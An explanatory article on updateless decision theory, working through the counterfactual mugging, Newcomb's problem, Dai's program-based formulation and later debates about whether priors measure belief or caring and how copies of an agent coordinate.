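# Updateless decision theory and whether an agent's preferences should stay constant across decisions

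## Possible worlds, plans and the counterfactual mugging

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should use the probabilities it held at the start to choose one plan for all the situations it might face, then follow that plan whatever it later observes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. His post did not yet use the name, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

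The more familiar procedure is to learn first and then choose whichever act looks best given what one has learned. The two procedures usually lead to the same behaviour. When they do not, a person who follows the familiar procedure can reverse her ranking of two options between morning and noon, although nothing she values has changed. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a reversal is a fault and, if it is, about what a rational agent should have held constant to avoid it.

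### Worlds, probabilities and plans

A commuter is about to leave home. The radio will forecast rain or a dry day, the forecast may be wrong, and she will take her umbrella or leave it. A *possible world* is one complete way things might be, including what the agent does in it. If nothing else matters to her, "the radio forecasts rain, she leaves the umbrella, the day stays dry" describes one such world. Her *utility function* gives each world a number, which Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, explains as the extent to which the agent values that possibility. In this example, staying dry without carrying the umbrella scores 0, carrying it scores −2 in any weather, and getting soaked scores −10.

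Before she turns on the radio, she also has a *prior*, the probabilities she starts with. Leaving her own act open, she gives 0.3 to a rain forecast followed by rain, 0.1 to a rain forecast followed by a dry day, 0.1 to a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.5 to a dry forecast followed by a dry day. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Without the radio, leaving the umbrella behind would have an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) = −4, and taking it would have −2.

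With the radio on, she can *update*. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, describes this as ruling out the possible environments that conflict with the observed facts. A forecast of rain rules out every world with a dry forecast. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so the probability of rain becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Leaving the umbrella now scores −7.5, and taking it scores −2. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and leaving the umbrella scores about −1.7, slightly better than taking it.

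She could also have decided in bed, before hearing the forecast. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible forecasts and two acts, she has four policies. Taking the umbrella only after a forecast of rain has an expected value of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.8 under her prior. Always taking it is worth −2, never taking it −4, and doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests −4.2. So the policy that is best *ex ante*, before the observation, prescribes the same acts that look best *ex post*, after it.

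That agreement has a simple explanation. The value of a policy splits into one term for each forecast:

EU(policy) = P(rain forecast) × EU(her act after it, given that forecast) + P(dry forecast) × EU(her act after it, given that forecast)

Each term depends only on what she does after that forecast, so she can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately, as an agent who updates does. Splitting the sum this way assumes that what she would do after one forecast doesn't affect what happens to her after the other.

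According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory*, early decision theorists believed that a series of decisions reduces to a single choice among strategies, or whole plans, but few hold this view now. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) identifies more recent forerunners of UDT. David Gauthier argued in 1994 for deciding by global policy, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea in 2004 to a problem with infinitely many choices.

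### Causal and evidential decision theory

The umbrella neither affects the weather nor gives any information about it. When an act might affect an outcome without giving information about it, or the reverse, the phrase "the probability of an outcome if the agent acts this way" needs an interpretation, and the two leading theories interpret it differently.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) weights each outcome by how probable it would be as a causal result of the act. CDT does not favor an act merely because it is a sign of a good outcome. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so a correlation between act and outcome counts even if the act does not cause the outcome.

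Meacham writes evidential and causal decision theory as one formula, EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w), where the sum runs over possible worlds w, u(w) is the utility of w, and cr(w : a) is a placeholder for a probability. The formula gives evidential expected utility when that probability is the agent's probability for w conditional on the act a, and causal expected utility when it is the probability of w "imaged" on a (roughly, the probability that w would come about if the agent were to do a).

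The standard case in which CDT and EDT conflict is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did, while taking only the opaque box makes it highly probable that the million is there. CDT therefore favours taking both boxes, and EDT favours taking one.

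One-boxing can be the better policy even when the predictor is fallible. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box still has an expected value of $750,000, against $251,000 for taking both. They define the ex ante standpoint by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, moment. One-boxing is best from that standpoint, so EDT agrees with the best plan in Newcomb's problem, though it does not in every problem.

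### The counterfactual mugging

Five months before Dai's proposal, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) described a case in which neither EDT nor CDT follows the best plan. Omega, an imaginary being that is always honest and can predict what people would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Your choice affects only whether you keep the $100.

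There are two policies to compare, paying when asked and refusing when asked. If utility is simply proportional to dollars, their values are these:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +10,000 | −100 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is better by an expected $4,950 when judged before the toss, but worse by $100 once the coin has landed tails. Unlike the commuter's sum, this one doesn't split into separate terms, because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.

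Nesov ruled out the easy ways to resolve the problem. Someone who had heard of the deal in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, so that paying would cost less than refusing even after tails. But this agent learns of the game only after the coin has landed, so it never had that chance. The "value before the toss" is therefore calculated from a position the agent was never in, knowing the terms but not the result. Omega makes the offer only once, so the agent can't gain a reputation with Omega by paying. Nesov also stipulates that the coin shows the same result in practically all parallel branches of a quantum universe, so the agent can't take comfort in branches where it fell the other way.

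Paying can be the better policy even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega is right with probability q, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 before the toss and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q exceeds 0.505. The result is more sensitive to what else the agent thought it might meet. One commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior probability is p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega, refusing is better once p passes roughly one third. The case for paying therefore depends on the agent's prior, and Nesov's arithmetic is based on one in which Omega has no such rival.

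The same structure can occur without Omega. Demski and Garrabrant give a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules for Bob's own losses make honesty his best course. If Alice draws Low, showing the card costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents. But Bob understands how Alice thinks. If her policy is to show Low cards, he will read a hidden card as High, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws High. That policy has an expected loss of 50 cents, compared with 25 cents for never showing a card, even though showing a Low card is cheaper once she has drawn it.

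### A reversal without a change of values

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if its later ranking of the options still open to it agrees with its earlier ranking of the plans that contain them. LessWrong's wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates a familiar failure, impatience, with people who discount hyperbolically. They value $100 in one week as much as $200 in two weeks, but much prefer the $200 when both dates are a year further off. They set an alarm in the evening and switch it off in the morning. The weight they give to a reward changes as it gets closer, so it is natural to blame the reversal on unsteady preferences.

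The mugging has a different source, a change in the agent's probabilities. The agent values $10,000 at 10,000 and a loss of $100 at −100 both before and after the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, traces the two 0.5s in the payer's calculation to the fair coin: each outcome had a probability of one half until Omega flipped it, and someone only now hearing about the problem can still calculate with those figures. An agent who updates on being told of tails drops the heads worlds and gives tails probability 1, so it multiplies the $10,000 by zero.

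EDT shows this most clearly. An EDT agent asked to commit before it learns the result will agree to pay, provided that it treats its own choice as evidence of what Omega predicts, but it will refuse after it has seen tails. For CDT, the reversal can come before the agent learns the result. Suppose Omega makes its prediction from a detailed scan of the agent. According to LessWrong, a CDT agent will commit to paying if the offer comes before the scan, because the commitment then helps to cause the prediction. If the offer comes after the scan, the agent will refuse even while the result is still unknown, because nothing it does can now affect the prediction.

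Either kind of agent might still pay if it suspected that it was the simulation Omega runs to predict it. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that gives equal probability to being real and being simulated finds one-boxing better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. In the mugging, a simulated agent in a heads world would also seem to see tails, so seeing tails would not rule heads out. This gives the agent a reason to pay only if the simulated agent cares about money that goes to its real counterpart. In its pure form, the puzzle concerns an agent that is certain that it is real and that the coin fell tails.

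Intuitions about that agent are unsteady. According to LessWrong, its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people agree to pay once they picture Omega as a regular part of their surroundings that often makes such offers. But that picture brings back the repeated dealings that Nesov excluded. One commenter on Nesov's post held that anyone who wants, beforehand, to be the sort of person who pays had better pay when the time comes. Another answered that the even chance of $10,000 no longer exists when Omega asks, and that handing over $100 does not restore it.

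Both agents could accept the same utility function. The one who refuses keeps that function and still judges each act by everything she knows, but she gives up her earlier ranking of the two policies. The one who pays keeps that ranking, but to do so he must go on giving half the weight to a world he knows is not his own. Advice to "keep your preferences constant" does not settle which of them is right, because it could apply to the values placed on complete worlds, the probabilities that weight them, or the ranking of plans that the two together produce.

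## How updateless decision theory chooses, and what it holds fixed

In the counterfactual mugging, the agent that refuses to pay reverses its ranking of the two policies when it revises its probabilities. Wei Dai's proposal, UDT, omits that revision. An agent that follows UDT still uses what it observes, but at a different point in the calculation.

### A decision as the output of a program

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial intelligence. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of data, X, which records all its memories and sensory input. It must return an output, Y, which is its decision. Dai wants to know what S should be, so "run S" doesn't settle which output to return.

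He compares two outputs by asking what would follow if S, given X, returned one instead of the other. Some consequences are computational. If a larger program runs S as a subroutine (a smaller program that it calls) and supplies X, the larger program receives S's output, Y, and one can trace the effect of Y through the rest of the run. Other consequences are logical. A program may instead run a different program, S′, that always returns the same output as S for the same input. Choosing an output for S then also settles what S′ returns. So if a predictor such as Omega uses a procedure that reliably matches S, its result depends on what S returns, although no signal passes from the agent to Omega.

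Dai treats the physical universe in the same way, as a program that contains S. This world-program leaves open what the agent does, so it does not yet describe a possible world. Once S supplies its outputs, the program can run to the end, and the record of that run, which Dai calls an execution history, describes one.

The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so Dai gives S a list of all the programs it cares about, ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, and a utility function over lists of histories, ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, with one history for each program. Because the utility function scores the whole list at once, it can represent preferences about how events in one world should go together with events in another. If the agent's preferences about each program do not depend on what happens in the others, this function splits into a probability for each program and a utility for each history. These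 are the familiar prior and utility function, which are enough to analyze the counterfactual mugging.

When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. It estimates how probable each list of histories would be if it returned Y, multiplies each probability by the utility of that list, and adds up the results. It then returns the output with the highest sum.

Dai assumed that the estimates come from a "mathematical intuition" that gives the agent beliefs about the consequences of its outputs. He left open how this intuition should work, which is the problem of logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that computation could settle). He also left open how to translate a person's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. He described even the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder.

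The procedure has no updating step. S may find that some of its programs never call it with X and do not otherwise depend on its output for X. S can ignore these programs because they add the same amount to every output's score. Setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest would not change which output scores highest.

### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote the counterfactual mugging as a program of a few lines. The agent starts with a balance of $100. In his version Omega asks for the money after heads, so the sides of the coin are swapped here to match Nesov's. If the coin lands tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction procedure, which works out what S would return on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor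 and a utility equal to the final balance, the scores are these:

| What S returns on "tails" | Balance if tails | Balance if heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Paying comes out ahead by 4,950, the same margin as in the calculation made before the toss, even though this agent calculates after receiving the input "tails". S uses the input to identify which question it is answering. S still includes the heads run in the sum, because that run depends, through Omega's prediction, on S's answer to that question.

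Omega need not be perfect. Dai requires only that returning "give $100" makes the corresponding prediction more likely by a sufficient margin.

### Betting as if one had updated

Dai's second example shows why an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. A program draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, S receives the record of the colours so far and returns a probability p that the next ball is red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂ (1 − p) if it is white. Both numbers are zero or negative, and a confident wrong prediction scores far below zero. The agent wants the highest average total score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls could come out.

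An agent who updates would start at 1/2 and move to 4/9 after one red ball. Dai's agent gets 4/9 too, without revising its probabilities. Consider the answer p that S gives to the input "one red ball so far". Half of all the orders begin with a red ball, and the program calls S with this input only in those. In four ninths of them the second ball is also red. The answer therefore contributes

½ × [4/9 × log₂ p + 5/9 × log₂ (1 − p)]

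to the average score, and nothing else in the average depends on p. The expression in brackets is greatest when p = 4/9. An agent who updated would discard the orders that begin with a white ball and rescale the others, which removes the ½ at the front. But the ½ is there whatever p is, so removing it can't change which p is best.

Dai printed a sample run in which the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The predicted probabilities of red were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, and then 0 for the last three balls, when no red ones remained. The total score was about −7.98. The total is the same whatever order the balls come out in, because this way of predicting assigns each of the 252 possible colour sequences a probability of 1/252, and log₂(1/252) is about −7.98.

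Updating works for the urn, as it did for the commuter, because what S predicts after a red ball has no effect on runs that begin with a white ball. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) accordingly describes expected utility maximisation with updating as an approximation of UDT that works in most situations.

### From the best act to the best policy

In the original proposal, the agent looks for the best output for the one input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states this version, now usually called UDT 1.0, as a formula:

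EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E stands for a list of histories, one for each program, and the sum runs over all such lists. M, the mathematical intuition, returns the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities sum to 1. McAllister notes that M does not need to read the programs' source code, as long as it can supply the probabilities.

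LessWrong explains the formula by comparing it with evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT maximises expected utility conditional on both the act and the observation, whereas UDT 1.0 maximises it conditional on the act alone. Like EDT, UDT 1.0 takes into account correlations between acts and predictions.

A simple coin game shows a weakness in UDT 1.0. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that likes money should take the $20 however the coin lands.

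A UDT 1.0 agent can nevertheless take $10. Suppose it sees heads. It then chooses only its answer to "heads" and must estimate its answer to "tails" as it would any other unknown fact. Let r be its probability that it would choose $10 on tails, and suppose it does not think that this answer depends on the present one. Choosing $10 is then worth 10r and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so $10 looks better whenever r exceeds two thirds. The same reasoning applies if the coin lands tails, so the agent takes the smaller sum either way because it expects itself to.

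According to LessWrong, Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 sometimes fails to coordinate with itself and described the fault in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, a post of February 2010. His remedy, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy. In McAllister's notation, f is a mapping from every possible input to an output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and then returns f*(X), the output that f* assigns to the input it received. The input plays no part until f* is settled. In the coin game the agent compares four policies:

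| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | 0 |
| $20 | $10 | 0 |

The updateless agent picks the second row and takes $20 whichever side it sees. It doesn't need to guess what it would do on the other side, because the policy includes that choice too.

A UDT 1.0 agent would also take the $20 if its mathematical intuition implied that its two answers always match. In Dai's own example, no such assumption helps. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $10 only if they choose differently. If each copy assumes that the other will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If each assumes that the other will choose differently, both options look equally good, so they might both choose A and get nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares policies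 and finds that the best two are A for copy 1 and B for copy 2, or the reverse. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way, and each carries out its part of the chosen policy.

Dai had come close to this idea in the urn example, where he suggested that S could approximate the best predictions by generating random functions from histories to predictions and calculating the average score of each. This amounts to a search among policies. He later explained that he had expected choosing single outputs to produce the best policy without further instruction.

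The choice of f* does not depend on any input, so an agent could in principle make it once, before observing anything. Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks why the agent would not then simply bind itself at the start. He answers that an agent can't think through every possible commitment at the moment it comes into existence. UDT lets it work out the commitment later, when the situation arises, and then act as though it had made the commitment at the start.

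### Three things that could stay constant

The advice to keep preferences constant could apply to the utility function over complete outcomes, the ranking of policies, or the ranking of the acts now available. An agent who follows UDT keeps the first two constant and lets the ranking of acts vary.

The example of the commuter with the umbrella shows why nobody should want a constant ranking of acts. She does better to take the umbrella when she has no forecast and to leave it after a dry forecast, so she could keep her ranking of the acts constant only by ignoring the radio. Under UDT she makes the same switch, but her ranking of the four policies stays constant. The top policy is always "take it only after a forecast of rain", which prescribes different acts after different forecasts.

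| | An agent who updates | An agent who follows UDT |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of complete outcomes | Constant | Constant |
| Ranking of policies | Can reverse after an observation | Constant |
| Ranking of the acts now available | Varies with the observation | Varies with the observation |

The two agents differ only in the middle row, but the difference matters in ordinary life as well as in games with Omega. In LessWrong's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose that she loses 100 from a theft and a further 300 if she retaliates, and that Bob steals with probability 0.02 from people who would retaliate and 0.5 from people who would not. Her expected value is 0.02 × (−400) = −8 under a policy of retaliating and 0.5 × (−100) = −50 under a policy of letting thefts go. Once Bob has stolen, however, she ends up at −400 if she retaliates and −100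 if she lets it go.

Standard game theory judges Alice's threat at that later point. It rules out any equilibrium that depends on a threat the agent would not want to carry out when the time came, a requirement known as subgame perfection. UDT drops this requirement. Alice ranks the policies the same way after the theft as before it, so she retaliates, at a cost of 300, even though the deterrent has already failed in this instance. The policy is worth having only if Bob can tell what sort of person she is, because otherwise it does not affect his probability of stealing.

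A constant ranking of policies does not determine the prior and the utility function separately, because only their product enters the sum. In the mugging, equal weights on heads and tails make paying better than refusing by 4,950. Suppose another agent gives tails a weight of 0.8 and heads 0.2, but values each dollar received after heads four times as highly. For this agent, paying is better by 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 4 × 10,000 = 7,920, or 1.6 times as much. The difference between any other two policies would also be 1.6 times as large for the second agent, so both agents would rank all policies alike. An observer could not tell from their choices among policies whether they disagreed about the coin or about the value of money.

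### The prior as a measure of caring

This leaves room for different views of what the prior is. *Towards a New Decision Theory* had introduced the probabilities as part of a way to represent the agent's preferences. It had also suggested that a general decision theory should by default allow for every mathematical structure existing physically, since nobody can rule that out. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Dai set out four ways to understand the weights on possible worlds:

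- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some possible worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai objected that the weights are arbitrary under all four readings. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights already contains information. One well-known proposal gives each world the probability that a universal computer would produce it from random input, which favours worlds that a short program can generate. But there are many universal computers, and total ignorance provides no basis for choosing one. Dai leaned towards the last reading, the *caring measure*, because people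 are allowed to have arbitrary values. He acknowledged that this adds another hard problem to those already classed as problems about values, where it may never be solved.

On this reading, updating is a change of preference. After tails, an agent who updates multiplies the weight of every heads world by zero. If the weights measure caring, the agent has stopped caring about worlds that mattered to it a moment before, so an agent who refuses has changed its preferences. If the weights are beliefs, the same multiplication means the agent has learned which way the coin fell, and an agent who refuses has kept its preferences.

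One commenter on Dai's post objected that this makes belief a matter of taste. There are possible worlds in which a god exists, so a creationist and a rational atheist would differ only in which worlds they cared about. The commenter also asked why an agent free to choose its weights shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which puts all its weight on worlds where everything turns out well.

Dai replied that people do not choose their weights for comfort, for the same reason that they do not rewrite their utility functions to give every outcome infinite value. Someone who cares about many possible worlds wants to act well in all of them, and pretending to care about only one would not serve that aim. He also asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if somebody proved to you that all possible worlds are real, since you would win in some of them. If you would carry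 on much as before, you already care more about simple, orderly worlds than about lucky ones. The commenter called this a good point but still wondered what he would experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and it had not worked, which he took as evidence about the kind of world he lived in.

The reply works against the wishful thinker but does not answer the complaint about taste. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) imagines someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi wants to be able to call that estimate wrong in some important sense. Someone who holds the caring view can point out a mistake in the person's reasoning, if there is one. But if the estimate follows correctly from unusual weights that the person really has, then on this view the two of them merely care about different worlds.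 Dai accepted this consequence and assigned the choice of initial weights to moral philosophy, along with the choice of a utility function.

Matolcsi also gives a reason to think that belief and value are hard to separate, at least in unusual cases. He tries to define a probability by the bets a person would accept, and applies the definition to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p. Under this definition, her probability of heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two options.

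If she thinks two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, the answer is 1/3. If she thinks repeating the same experience adds no value, she compares a ½ chance of chocolate with the chance of getting at least one from the random draws, which is ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²). The two are equal when p is about 0.38. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences, although she knows everything there is to know about the coin. Matolcsi still finds probabilities useful for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, so his argument does not show that ordinary forecasts are statements of concern. UDT does not require the caring measure, since its formulas work the same way whichever of Dai's four readings is right.

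### Updating as indifference

Benja Fallenstein, another contributor to these discussions, turned the idea that updating is a form of indifference into a separate decision rule and called it *pseudo-Bayesian decision theory*. An agent that uses this rule keeps its prior, as in UDT, but doesn't care what happens in worlds where it does not exist as a conscious observer facing the decision at hand. It ranks policies by

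Σ p(w) × m(w, policy) × u(w, policy)

where p(w) is the prior probability of world w and u is the utility of what happens there under the policy. The new term, m, is 1 if the agent faces the decision as a conscious observer in that world and 0 if it does not.

An agent who updates would calculate the same sum and then divide it by the total probability of the worlds where m is 1. If the agent's policy doesn't affect that total, the division scales every policy's score equally, so both rules rank the policies the same way. Suppose that in the mugging Omega predicts the agent without creating a conscious simulation of it, and that utility is the change from the starting balance. Paying then scores 0.5 × (−100) + 0 = −50, and refusing scores 0. Dividing by 0.5 gives −100 and 0, the same figures as for an agent who has updated on tails.

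Fallenstein described this rule in order to reject it, using a case where the agent's policy affects the worlds in which it faces the decision. Omega wakes you after a long sleep and hands you a button that does nothing except cause you pain. Omega explains that it offers the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. Your choice has no effect on whether humanity survived. Suppose survival and extinction each have a prior probability of one half, survival is worth a large number L, extinction is worth 0, and the pain reduces utility by 1.

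The pseudo-Bayesian agent presses the button. If its policy is to press, it faces the decision only in the world where humanity survived, so the policy scores ½(L − 1). If its policy is not to press, it faces the decision only in the world where humanity died out, so the policy scores 0. An agent that follows UDT counts both worlds under both policies. Pressing then scores ½(L − 1) and not pressing scores ½L, so the agent doesn't press and avoids the pain. An agent that updates in the ordinary way does no better here than the pseudo-Bayesian one, because it also takes pressing as evidence that humanity survived.

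The rule's second defect is that adding the same constant to every utility can change the agent's choice. Normally this has no effect, because the constant raises every option equally. But this rule always counts a world without the observer as zero, so the constant can raise some options more than others when the agent's policy determines whether it will exist. The rule therefore requires a value for not existing, which ordinary updating does not need.

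Fallenstein allowed that somebody might really have such preferences. An extremely self-centred agent might care nothing for worlds in which it is not having its present experience. Then m × u is its utility function, and under UDT it should maximise that. It would refuse to pay Omega even though it had not updated. So UDT alone does not imply that an agent should pay. The answer also depends on whether the agent values what happens in the heads worlds. Such preferences are *indexical*, meaning that they refer to "me" and "now", so what they favour depends on who and where the agent is.

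In response to Fallenstein, Dai suggested an intermediate position, in which the agent cares less about worlds where it does not exist as an observer but still cares about them somewhat. Dai paired this with a mugging whose prize is only $101. If the agent values a dollar in the heads world at k times a dollar in the tails world, it should pay $100 for this prize only if 101k exceeds 100, which requires k to be above about 0.99. For the usual $10,000 prize, slight concern for the heads world is enough, since k need only exceed 0.01.

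### Paying is not generosity

The utility function in Dai's program counts only the agent's own balance. It assigns no value to Omega having the money, and the agent prefers having $100 to having nothing both before and after it pays. Describing the agent as caring about other worlds can still make it sound altruistic. The payment would also look like a gift to someone who saw only what happened after tails, because the agent gives Omega $100 and gets nothing back.

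Small changes to the game distinguish the two motives. If Omega paid no prize after heads, a policy of paying would be worth 0.5 × (−100) = −50 to this agent, so it would refuse, but someone who wanted Omega to have the money would still pay. If the $10,000 went to a stranger, the agent would also refuse, while a person who cared about strangers might well pay.

A selfish EDT agent that agrees to the deal before the toss acts on the same valuation that leads the UDT agent to pay. At that stage, an even chance of $10,000 for oneself at the risk of $100 looks like an ordinary gamble, not a kindness. The UDT agent keeps giving the heads outcome the same weight after the coin has landed. It does not need to acquire any new concern for its counterpart in the heads world, because its utility function already counted the money that counterpart would receive.

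## How one agent coordinates across possible worlds

An agent that pays Omega after tails carries out its part of a plan that benefits it only after heads. Nothing the agent does in one world has an effect in the other, so its *instances* (the agent as it exists in each world) cannot communicate. They can still coordinate because the same computation determines what each of them does.

### One computation in several places

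Two calculators of different makes, one on Earth and one on Mars, both show 391 when someone enters 17 × 23. Neither affects the other, but anyone who works out one's result also knows the other's. UDT applies this reasoning to instances of a decision procedure. Under UDT 1.1, every instance computes the same best policy, so instances that observe different things may act differently while still following one policy. In the counterfactual mugging, the shared computation is the agent's response to "tails", which Omega also works out when the coin lands heads.

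The usual comparison is with a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses a version in which each program knows the other is its copy and they cannot communicate. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

A CDT agent assigns a fixed probability p to the other agent cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the CDT agent defects whatever p is. But two copies of a deterministic program cannot choose differently, so they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. A UDT agent compares these two outcomes and cooperates, even if it cares only about its own payoff.

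The link between the two choices need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff as long as the probability of a match is above 75 per cent.

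These calculations work only if the agent can tell which other computations depend on its own. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as an unsolved problem. An opponent may run the same algorithm in another programming language or in disguised form, and an opponent that only partly resembles the agent is even harder to model. The problem is also difficult in principle, because a deterministic program returns only one output, so asking what would follow if it returned another means asking about a logical impossibility.

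One method searches for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. When it plays against an identical program, it finds no proof that any act yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. But the method can fail when it is used to advise a different program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. Then "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable, because the program never returns Med and in logic anything follows from a falsehood. The search may therefore recommend Med.

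The mugging also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in what the agent stands to gain. Each of the identical programs gains from joint cooperation, so self-interest is enough to motivate both. In the mugging, the agent gains nothing in the tails world by paying. A shared computation explains how the two worlds can be coordinated, but the agent in the tails world also needs a reason to want the result.

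### Nesov's proposal: share the values, not the procedure

Vladimir Nesov, who devised the counterfactual mugging, argued in an exchange with Dai that UDT uses its single global policy to solve two separate problems: how to coordinate the instances of an agent that face different situations, and how to keep the agent from losing interest in counterfactual worlds once an observation has ruled them out. He thought the policy was the wrong tool for coordination, and that the way it preserves the agent's interest in other worlds obscures what the second problem is.

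He thinks coordinating through a global policy is like securing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by making the players identical. Even in simple cases, the instances of one agent may have different amounts of computing power. For example, in Dai's game, two copies of an agent each win $10 only if one takes A and the other takes B. Suppose both copies examine the possible policies in the same order, starting with "both take A" and then "copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B". Copy 1 has time to examine them all and chooses the second policy, so it takes A. Copy 2 runs out of time after examining "both take A", so it also takes A, and neither copy wins anything even though they run the same code.

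A designer could patch this by limiting how much computation every instance spends on choosing the policy, or by arranging a hierarchy of decision procedures with access to more and more resources. Dai had proposed something similar but saw that the limit would be difficult to set, since a procedure with too little time may choose a terrible policy. Nesov's broader objection is that the instances may be working on different problems, in which case they have no reason to match each other's computing resources.

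He restated the other purpose, keeping an interest in counterfactual worlds, as a problem of preserving values. An agent that foresees an observation can rewrite itself beforehand so that the observation doesn't change its values, which is how a CDT agent might become a "Son of CDT" that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But the rewritten agent still ignores any counterfactual world that was not in its future when it made the change. Nesov concluded that the values have to cover counterfactual worlds, and differences in computing power, from the start.

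So he proposed that the instances of an agent should share a fixed definition of values, whether they are in the same world, in different worlds or at different times. Their decision procedures could differ, and would coordinate as those of unrelated agents would. This proposal keeps the utility of complete outcomes constant but doesn't require every instance to derive its act from the same ranking of policies.

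Sharing values would make coordination much easier. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma valued the sum of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating would then add 1 to the total whatever the other player did. So even a CDT agent would cooperate, whether or not the players ran the same program.

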